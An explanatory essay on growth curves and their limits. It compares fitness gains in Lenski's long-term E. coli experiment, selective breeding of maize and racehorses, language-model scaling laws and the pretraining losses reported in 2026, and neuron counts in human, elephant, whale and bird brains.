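Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived the power law from diminishing returns and competition between lineages, both of which biologists had observed in the flasks. Diminishing returns means that a beneficial mutation helps a fit bacterium less than an unfit one. Suppose the advantage of a typical beneficial mutation is s = s₀/w^g, where w is the bacterium's fitness relative to the ancestor, s₀ is the mutation's advantage in the ancestor, and g sets how steeply returns diminish.

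A new mutation's chance of surviving and taking over is about 2s, and if it does take over, it raises the logarithm of fitness by about s. Halving s therefore halves the number of successful mutations and also halves the benefit of each one, so fitness rises at a quarter of the rate. If k is the rate at the start, then:

d(ln w)/dt = k/w^(2g)

The solution is w = (1 + 2gkt)^(1/2g), which has the same form as the fitted power law. An exponent of 0.095 means g is about 5.3. At that value, a population 10% fitter than the ancestor gets about 60% as much benefit from a typical mutation as the ancestor would, and one 70% fitter gets about 6%.

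This version assumes that successful mutations arrive one at a time. In the flasks many spread at once, and since the bacteria don't have sex, the lineages carrying them must compete. When one lineage wins, the others' improvements disappear. Biologists call this clonal interference. It slows adaptation but leaves the shape of the curve much the same. A winning mutation takes a time roughly proportional to 1/s to spread and then adds s to log fitness, so progress per generation is still proportional to s².

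Some of the slowdown may come from the daily feeding schedule rather than from diminishing returns. Fitter bacteria finish their glucose earlier in the day, which leaves less time for a further advantage to have an effect. In *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (2018), this shorter growth period makes the slowdown steeper than diminishing returns alone would. *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (2015) also derives a power law from a model built around the daily cycle.

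Good and Desai showed that the fitness curve is weak evidence about its cause. In one of their models, mutations don't affect one another, and fitness has a ceiling because the bacteria gradually use up a finite stock of useful mutations. This model fitted the fitness data as well as diminishing returns did, because a large reserve of mutations with tiny benefits can keep fitness from reaching the ceiling until long after the experiment ends.

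Good and Desai could reject the simplest version of this model only by counting mutations in the bacteria's genomes. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski's model failed the same test, although a modified version came close to passing. They also found that a straight line, rising 0.2% every 1,000 generations, fits the last 40,000 generations almost as well as a slowing curve. So the fitness measurements are compatible with a distant ceiling, with slowing but endless growth, and (after the early burst) with no slowing at all.

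### What changed in the genomes

Good, McDonald and colleagues (*The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, 2017) sequenced all 12 populations at 500-generation intervals and found that beneficial mutations kept spreading and competing throughout, even as fitness gains shrank. Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues (*Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment*, 2016) found that beneficial mutations became a smaller share of new mutations as fitness rose, as expected if improvements were getting harder to find.

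Many of the improvements come from losing gene functions. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce and colleagues disabled genes one by one in the ancestor and in bacteria from generation 50,000. The two differed considerably in which mutations helped and by how much, but many beneficial mutations still worked by breaking a gene. A bacterium that lives only in glucose broth can save resources by dropping abilities it needed elsewhere. This source of improvement must eventually run out, because a genome has a limited number of genes to break.

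How fast a population improves also depends on its own history, which an average across populations can hide. Several populations evolved defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. Lenski and colleagues tested three of these, and they were fitter than the other six populations tested at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. Another population, Ara+1, had the lowest fitness of the nine and gained the least, although diminishing returns imply that the least fit population should gain the most. Lenski and colleagues suspect that it moved into a region of the fitness landscape with fewer beneficial mutations within reach.

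A 2026 paper, *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, gives a more detailed account of how a whole organism keeps improving. It treats the organism as a set of modules, each responsible for one function. When many mutations compete at once, selection first acts mostly on the modules whose improvement most increases fitness, until all modules improve at the same rate. The genetic changes in the LTEE are consistent with this theory, but the comparison is indirect because the experiment has no long record of how the individual functions changed.

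The largest change in the experiment, which the fitness curves don't show, was that one lineage began to eat citrate after about 31,000 generations. The broth also contains citrate, which researchers included to help the bacteria take up iron, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it when oxygen is present. When the graduate student Zachary Blount and his colleagues restarted evolution from the population's frozen ancestors, citrate use reappeared only among bacteria that already carried certain mutations, so the population had to acquire those first.

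The other 11 populations have always had citrate available, but none had evolved the ability to eat it by the time of the 2015 paper. The standard competition no longer measures fitness properly once a population can eat citrate, so Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski excluded the citrate-eating population from that point on. The power law therefore describes improvement at living on glucose. Nobody could have used it to predict that a population would evolve to eat a second food, and it gives no information about how many more foods the bacteria could evolve to eat.

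### Maize, horses and greyhounds

Breeders choose which organisms reproduce, so artificial selection can be much stronger than natural selection. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins began selecting maize at the University of Illinois. He kept seed from the ears with the most oil for one line and from those with the least for another, and did the same for protein. The original maize contained about 5% oil and 11% protein. After 100 generations, the high-oil line had reached about 20% oil and the high-protein line nearly 30% protein. Both were far beyond any plant in the founding population, and neither had clearly levelled off.

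The low-oil and low-protein lines both stalled. Oil content can't fall below zero, and the low-oil line came close to that limit, which explains its plateau. The low-protein line settled at around 4%. We can't infer from either plateau whether the high lines will stop.

Maize changed more in 100 generations than the bacteria's fitness has in 80,000, partly because the founding plants differed genetically, while the bacteria started out identical. Sexual reproduction let the breeders combine useful variants from different plants, which clonal interference prevents in the bacteria. When the breeders reversed the direction of selection in some lines after 48 generations, oil and protein content moved back, so decades of selection had not used up the heritable differences. In 2004 Cathy Laurie and colleagues found that roughly 50 regions of the genome affected oil content, mostly by small amounts,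 which is close to what MacKay's model assumes.

Racehorses are the usual counterexample. In *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans* (2008), the biologist Mark Denny fitted curves to race results and estimated a maximum speed for each species. Existing records were already close to these limits. Winning speeds in the Kentucky Derby had shown no clear upward trend since about 1950, and greyhound speeds had levelled off by the early 1970s. Secretariat's 1973 Derby record still stood 50 years later.

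The plateau in horses is less convincing evidence of a limit than it looks. A thoroughbred generation lasts about ten years, so the half-century after 1950 contains only about five generations. We could learn little about the eventual limit of the maize experiment from five generations. Denny also used the winners of a few famous races, where tactics and track conditions affect the time. Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson analysed a much larger set of British races in *Racehorses are getting faster* (2015) and found that speeds were still improving, particularly over short distances. Greyhounds breed much faster than horses, so their plateau is better evidence of a limit.

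The breeder's equation helps explain why running speed might stall when oil content doesn't. The equation, the single-trait counterpart of Lande's formula, gives the change per generation as heritability multiplied by how far the chosen parents exceed the average. If the chosen parents exceed the average by 10 units and heritability is 0.3, the next generation gains 3 units. Thoroughbreds come from a closed population with few founders, so breeders may run short of heritable variation even if a faster horse is physically possible. Breeders also select for winning, which depends on stamina, soundness and temperament as well as speed.

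Speed also depends on many parts working together. A runner needs strong muscles, light legs and bones that don't break, but lighter legs break more easily. A maize kernel can store more oil without a comparable engineering problem, though the selected lines yield much less grain than ordinary maize. The Illinois breeders accepted this loss because they were selecting for a single trait. Progress on one measure can therefore continue for a century while the plant becomes less useful as a crop. Breeding animals for larger brains also has drawbacks elsewhere in the body.

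### What a flask can tell us about machines

The experiment undermines the argument that a learner with a fixed task must soon run out of improvements. The bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations in glucose broth, which seems an exceptionally easy environment to master. However, the bacteria create part of the environment they are adapting to, whereas a model trained on a fixed set of text doesn't change the text. Most of the populations have split into lineages that coexist for thousands of generations, and a lineage can survive on what another leaves behind.

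Fitness also differs from a model's error because it measures success against a particular rival. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that the result depends on how the two are compared. LTEE researchers divide the evolved bacteria's growth by the ancestor's, but they could instead subtract one from the other over a whole day. Suppose the evolved bacteria double 7.5 times while the ancestor doubles 5 times. The ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 2.5 doublings. If the evolved bacteria later become more wasteful with glucose, food runs out sooner, and the counts might fall to 6.5 and 4. The difference is still 2.5, but the ratio has risen to 1.63.

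In Fink and Manhart's simulations, one measure of fitness can therefore keep rising after the other has levelled off. When they reanalysed the LTEE data, they found the same long-term trend on both measures, although the two ranked the populations differently at almost every time point. So the continued gains are real, but a ratio with no upper limit is easier to find in a competition than in a test where error can't go below zero. A language model's loss, for example, has a lower limit.

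Bacterial fitness must have a limit, since no cell can copy itself in zero time. Suppose that the ancestor takes an hour to divide in the broth and that no bacterium could divide in less than ten minutes. If we ignore the pause before growth begins each day, fitness couldn't exceed 6. On the fitted power law, the bacteria would reach that limit after about 30 billion generations, or 12 million years of daily transfers. A limit that distant would have no effect on any experiment people could run. *Record dynamics of evolving metastable systems* (2020), which models the same bacteria with a logarithmic curve, also points out that a logarithmic trend can't continue forever and that a bounded curve can look just like it over a finite range.

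For machine learning, the method of testing may be more useful than the curve itself. Engineers can also fit rival formulas to early results and check which one best predicts later results that were held back. A formula with a ceiling becomes less credible if it repeatedly underestimates progress, as the hyperbola did. But success in such a test supports a formula's forecasts only over a similar range. The 2015 test extended the bacterial record by a fifth, which gives little reason to rely on the same curve for a thousandfold extension.

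Some causes of the bacterial slowdown are more likely than others to apply to machine learning. Clonal interference mostly doesn't apply, because engineers can combine improvements that different teams discovered. The shortening of the daily growth period is specific to the flask experiment. Diminishing returns could well apply, since easy improvements tend to come first in engineering too, but the bacterial exponent of 0.095 reflects how mutations interact in *E. coli* and can't be used to estimate the exponent for a neural network. When a model stops gaining much from one kind of data, engineers can also deliberately give it another, much as the citrate lineage gained a new food source by chance.

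## Scaling laws for language models and the loss curves of 2020 to 2026

Engineers extrapolate the progress of language models much as Lenski's group extrapolated that of the bacteria, by fitting a formula to early results and checking it against later ones. The formula, called a scaling law, relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. Because text is partly unpredictable, loss can't fall below a certain floor, whereas the curve fitted to the bacteria has no limit. Researchers don't know how low the floor is, or whether models would stop becoming more capable if they reached it.

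### The Chinchilla formula

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The pretraining loss is the average over a long stretch of held-out text, measured in nats. It is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss.

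At DeepMind, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they summarised the results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, and the fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

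E is the irreducible loss. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink as power laws and never quite reach zero. More of one input can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. By this formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85 after training on 1.4 trillion tokens, because the data term would remain.

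Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. And 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, which makes the data term 0.163. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used nearly as much computing power, but with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the text:

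| Model | Parameters | Tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Imaginary larger Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The imaginary model would need about a hundred times Chinchilla's computing power, since the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. The total loss would fall by only 6%, but the part above E, which a model could still remove, would fall by half, from 0.247 to 0.124. Whether this is a good result for that much computing power depends on how much of the loss is E.

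These constants are now mainly of historical interest, as are those in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI. The 2020 formula for model size had an exponent of 0.076 and no E, so taken literally it predicted that loss would fall to zero as models grew. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible. They noticed that their formulas for data and computing power contradicted each other below a loss of about 1.7, and guessed that this might be close to the unpredictability of language itself. They also advised spending most additional computing power on larger models, which Chinchilla showed to be a mistake. Developers have since moved away from Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter too, because a smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run.

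The 2022 fit also contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data points read off one of the published charts and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The new constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, close to the 1.94 from the old ones. But further scaling could remove only about 0.16 of that loss, over a third less than the 0.25 under the old constants. Two fits to the same experiments can therefore give nearly the same loss for existing models but different estimates of how much further it can fall.

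Within a single family of models, the extrapolations can be very accurate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The formula also included a floor, but OpenAI didn't publish its value.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

One theory starts from the number of ways data can vary. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but faces differ mostly in a few respects, such as pose, lighting and expression. Mathematicians call the set of realistic images a manifold, and its dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in it. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan propose in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) that a network with N parameters in effect divides the manifold into about N patches and fits a simple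 function on each.

Halving the width of every patch takes 2^d times as many patches. With a straight-line fit, the error inside a patch is proportional to the square of its width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d). Doubling the parameters halves the reducible loss if d is 4, but if d is 40, halving it takes 1,024 times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in small networks trained on data whose dimension they could control.

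The theory gives strange answers for language. The exponent of 0.076 from 2020 implies about 53 dimensions, while Chinchilla's 0.34 implies about 12. Part of the discrepancy arises because the 2020 formula has no floor, which makes the curve look shallower than it is. The theory doesn't show where the floor is. Patches can keep shrinking forever, so the loss should keep approaching the noise in the data, however large that noise is.

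In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, such as closing a bracket or knowing which country Paris is in, and that a network learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the usefulness of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k^1.3, then after a network has learned the first n skills, the loss from those it hasn't learned is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.3, so learning ten times as many skills halves the remaining loss.

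To test this, they built an artificial data set from many parity problems, the odd-or-even puzzles that natural selection can't solve by gradual steps, and made some puzzles far more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle rather abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. If language works the same way, individual abilities can appear suddenly even when the loss curve is smooth.

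On this theory, the power law continues indefinitely if the list of skills is endless, but if the list is finite, it breaks when the rare skills run out. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully, reaches a similar result from different mathematics, with the loss levelling off once a model has captured all of a finite number of features in the data. Until then, the finite and endless cases look the same, which is the problem Good and Desai met when they tried to rule out a distant ceiling for the bacteria.

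The skills theory also explains why loss can be a poor guide to whether a model has learned important skills. How often a skill is needed determines how much it lowers the loss, but has little to do with how important it is. The ability to spot a mistake in a research-level proof might help with one token in many millions, so a model could acquire it with almost no visible effect on the loss curve.

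### From the reported slowdown to the losses of 2026

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Many commentators concluded that scaling up pretraining would bring little further improvement. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but for a while outsiders couldn't check the claim because the company kept its models' losses secret.

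OpenAI published its models' losses two years after the first reports. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use the loss as a shared measure for deciding when to slow down. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on it, and GPT-4 about 0.91. In 2026 the company's models went below 0.8. Pachocki writes that once OpenAI's researchers upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the perplexity was about 2.7 options for GPT-3.5, 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

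The reports of a slowdown were accurate about the loss. According to the newsletter thezvi, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes just under one at the later rate.

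The figure of seven depends on how one fits the trend. METR puts the acceleration at anywhere from four to ten times, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A straight line also describes the years before 2026 poorly. The loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly moved, so 0.022 a year is an average of a steep fall and a long flat stretch.

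The flat stretch may need more explaining than the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. In this view, a model that arrived around March 2026 combined two years of accumulated research, and later models used computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and in smaller part to AI doing the research.

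If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide to future losses than either of METR's slopes. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or somewhat under 0.06 a year. Extrapolating from the slope since February would then overstate future progress, because that slope reflects a period of catching up after a delay.

### Could the break be an artefact?

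The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company took its measurements. The blogger thezvi, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so losses from before and after the change may not be directly comparable. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose a model's losses on a page of code add up to 250 nats. If the tokenizer splits the page into 280 tokens, the average is 0.89. If a newer tokenizer makes longer tokens and needs only 270, the average is 0.93, although the model predicts the page equally well. A change like this could have hidden real progress between 2023 and 2025 and made the later acceleration look larger. But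 it happened in 2024, so it can't alone have caused a sharp fall in 2026.

The choice of test text could matter more. A model will predict OpenAI's code better if its training data includes more code, or more code in a similar style, even if it hasn't improved at anything else. Pachocki partly concedes this point. He considers code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on.

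Two results from other companies suggest that the acceleration is at least partly real. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, places that near the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one other developer has reached the new range. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve for a different data set, so its level can't be compared with OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, although the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte in future, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer but not that of the test text.

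### How much depends on the floor

OpenAI doesn't know how unpredictable its code is. Nobody can read the floor off a curve that is still falling, and the floor for web text in the Chinchilla formula says nothing about the floor for one company's software. Yet most of what one might want to conclude from the published losses depends on it. The table shows what the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would mean with different floors, and what a further fall to 0.69 would add:

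| Floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Share removed | Share of the rest removed at 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 16% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 37% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 71% | out of reach |

If the loss floor is 0.6, OpenAI's models since GPT-4 have closed about half of the gap between GPT-4's loss and the floor. If the floor is 0.3, they have closed a quarter of it.

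The difference is larger when expressed in computing power. If the reducible loss on this code fell at the Chinchilla rate, halving with every hundredfold increase in compute, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would correspond to about 80 times the effective compute with a floor of 0.6, but only six to seven times with a floor of 0.3. This rate is only an illustration, because the true exponents for code are unpublished.

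The floor affects whether 2026 was surprising. Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that steady pace, the Chinchilla rate removes 29% of the reducible loss annually. Starting from a loss of 0.9, the first-year fall would be about 0.17 with a floor of 0.3, and about 0.09 with a floor of 0.6. METR's measured slope of 0.156 is slightly slower than the first figure and nearly twice as fast as the second. In both cases the fall should get smaller every year, because there is less reducible loss left to remove. For the loss to keep falling in a straight line, inputs would have to grow ever faster or methods would have to improve.

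Better predictors can only lower estimates of the floor. In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text and estimated its unpredictability at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Chinchilla's E of 1.69 nats per token is roughly 0.6 bits per letter, if a token has about four characters. But E is only the loss that one family of models seems to approach, given its training method and how much earlier text it can use. A better-designed model, or one with more context, might go below it. For example, seeing the bug report may make the next line of a program obvious when it looked random from the current file alone.

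Pachocki expects progress on perplexity to appear to slow as models approach the floor, while smaller gains bring larger leaps in intelligence. This is plausible and matches Gwern's view of the last fractions of a bit, but it is hard to test because a slow fall in loss may mean that models are improving even more than when the loss falls quickly. Without an independent estimate of the floor, a slowdown caused by approaching it looks the same as one caused by a lack of data or ideas.

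### More capability at the same loss

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the post that accompanied Anthropic's curve, argues that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text, and doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Jared Kaplan, who wrote the post, also worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

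Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from several dozen benchmarks. The Chinese news site IT之家 lists his figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
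| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The two models scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with almost equal losses.

Pretraining still mattered. GPT-4.5 did not get the reasoning training, yet it scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. But o3 scored twelve points higher than GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss, so loss does not rank these models correctly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also attributes much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning.

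The loss is constant because it is the model's loss before reinforcement learning. The interesting finding is how much more capability a developer could get from nearly the same pretrained model. Part of the reason is that the loss measures single predictions, while a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model that can't tell in a single prediction whether a long string contains an odd number of ones may still get the answer by counting them in writing. Pachocki agrees that this kind of reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

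AI capabilities improved faster during the years when OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that people were saying at the time that pretraining had hit a wall.

The timing at different companies supports the view that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, finds that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, which would make sense if large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning arrived there later. One of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no acceleration. It came from a test that gives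 models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions.

In 2026 the pattern reversed. The loss began to fall much faster, but according to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's index or in its own. In a research note of 5 December, METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and raw prediction has varied over time in OpenAI's models. If so, reinforcement learning may have driven the index while pretraining stood still, and pretraining may since have begun to account for some of the index's rise. Alternatively, the benchmarks in these indices may be poor measures of whatever the lower loss has added, such as the ability to solve open mathematical problems.

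### From a floor on loss to a ceiling on capability

A low loss shows only how high the floor can be. Once a model has reached 0.76 on OpenAI's code, the floor for that code can't be higher than 0.76. A flat curve doesn't prove that losses have reached a floor. OpenAI's losses stayed close to 0.9 from 2023 to 2025, and a levelling curve fitted to them would have put the floor near 0.9. That plateau had some other cause, and the plateau in racehorses may too.

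A model that reached the lowest possible loss would predict the next token of existing text as well as possible. It could still improve by learning to use its predictions better, as o1 and o3 did, or by learning from rewards for results that no existing text contains. Similarly, nobody could have predicted the bacteria's switch to citrate from their fitness curve.

Conversely, the loss on a codebase could keep falling because models get better at guessing variable names and particular programmers' habits, with no gain in anything people care about. thezvi raises this doubt about the mathematics, asking how much of the jump in ability the lower loss caused, when so much else about the models was improving at the same time.

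Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. That makes the forecast hard to disprove, the same complaint Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made about the strong scaling hypothesis. A more informative test would be to name the tasks in advance and compare base models with different losses after the same reinforcement learning. If models closer to the floor stopped gaining on tasks known to be solvable, that would be some evidence that pretraining had reached its own ceiling.

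## Brain size, wiring and energy

Adding parameters lowers a language model's loss, though each addition helps less than the one before. The nearest biological counterpart is a larger brain, with more neurons and more connections between them. Large brains have evolved separately in several groups of mammals, so there are many cases to compare, but the comparisons are hard to interpret because a brain's weight is a poor guide to how many neurons it contains.

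### Neurons in different brains

Biologists long estimated neuron numbers by counting cells in thin slices of brain and scaling up. In 2005 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague introduced a faster method. They grind brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain intact, then stain the nuclei. They count the nuclei in a few drops and scale the count up to the total volume. A second stain shows which nuclei came from neurons.

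Brain mass rises faster with neuron count in rodents than in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain is only 10 or 11 times as heavy, according to Herculano-Houzel's review in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). The contrast is also strong in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and planning. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 species and found that the mass of the cortex grows as the 1.09 power of its neuron count in primates and as the 1.69 power in other mammals. A cortex with ten times as many neurons is therefore 12 times as heavy in primates and 49 times as heavy in other mammals. The difference arises because neurons get much bigger in larger brains, except in primates.

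A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its weight. A rodent brain of the same weight would have about 12 billion. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up, and that its large number of neurons may be enough to explain human abilities.

Cell counts show that human brains pack neurons as other primate brains do. This is the best biological support for the idea that size alone can do a great deal, but the counts don't show how the cells connect, so they can't establish that only size changed. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites evidence that humans have more wiring beneath the prefrontal cortex than other primates do, even after accounting for brain size, and wider columns of cells in parts of that cortex.

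*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported three times as many neurons in an African elephant as in a person, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex had about a third as many neurons as a human one, so its larger total does not necessarily contradict the idea that neurons explain ability.

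| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale (nuclei) | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Minke whale (slices) | | | 12.8 billion |
| Pilot whale (slices) | 3.6 kg | | 37.2 billion |

Whales are a harder case because the two counting methods give different results. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used brain slices from ten long-finned pilot whales and estimated that the species has nearly twice as many cortical neurons as humans. If that estimate is right, the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people outperform whales.

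Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, ground up half of a minke whale's brain and found a quarter as many cortical neurons as an earlier study of the species had estimated from brain slices. They argue that the slice method grossly overestimates whales' neuron counts. Their laboratory had already predicted only about 3 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale, using the scaling rules that Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, found in whales' hoofed relatives.

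Mortensen and colleagues put their sampling error at about 8%, which can't explain a twelvefold gap between 3 billion and 37 billion neurons, so at least one count must have a systematic error. The lower figure looks more likely because the new count covered the whole hemisphere and roughly matched a prediction. But it comes from one animal of a different species, and from researchers whose theory depends on the number being low. Using one method on each half of the same pilot whale's brain would probably show which count is wrong.

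Crows and parrots have small brains but impressive abilities. According to *Bird brains*, a commentary on counts by Olkowicz and colleagues, songbird and parrot brains contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same weight. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* notes that some of these birds have as many neurons as some primates in the pallium, the region that includes the cortex in mammals. Neuron count therefore fits these birds' abilities much better than brain weight does.

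### What extra neurons buy

Among primates, absolute brain size predicts performance on cognitive tests better than brain size relative to the body. Capuchin monkeys have large brains for their bodies, but gorillas outperform them. In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues extended the comparison to 36 species, including birds and elephants, and again found that absolute brain volume was the best predictor. In one of their two tasks, an animal had to reach around a transparent cylinder for food instead of grabbing straight for it.

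Ravens later did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result on a wider set of tests. In birds, inventing new behaviour correlates with larger brains and more neurons in the pallium, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*.

None of this shows how much ability another billion neurons would add. The best species succeed on nearly every trial of the cylinder task, so it can't reveal differences among them. Species also differ in eyesight, patience and interest in food, and related species resemble one another for reasons unrelated to brain size. Humans are the only species in the comparison above the great apes, and their abilities partly reflect schooling.

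Among humans, brain size and intelligence are correlated, but weakly. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people in a 2015 meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 in a preregistered study of 13,608 people. A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average would score 3.6 points higher on average (0.24 × 15, the standard deviation of IQ).

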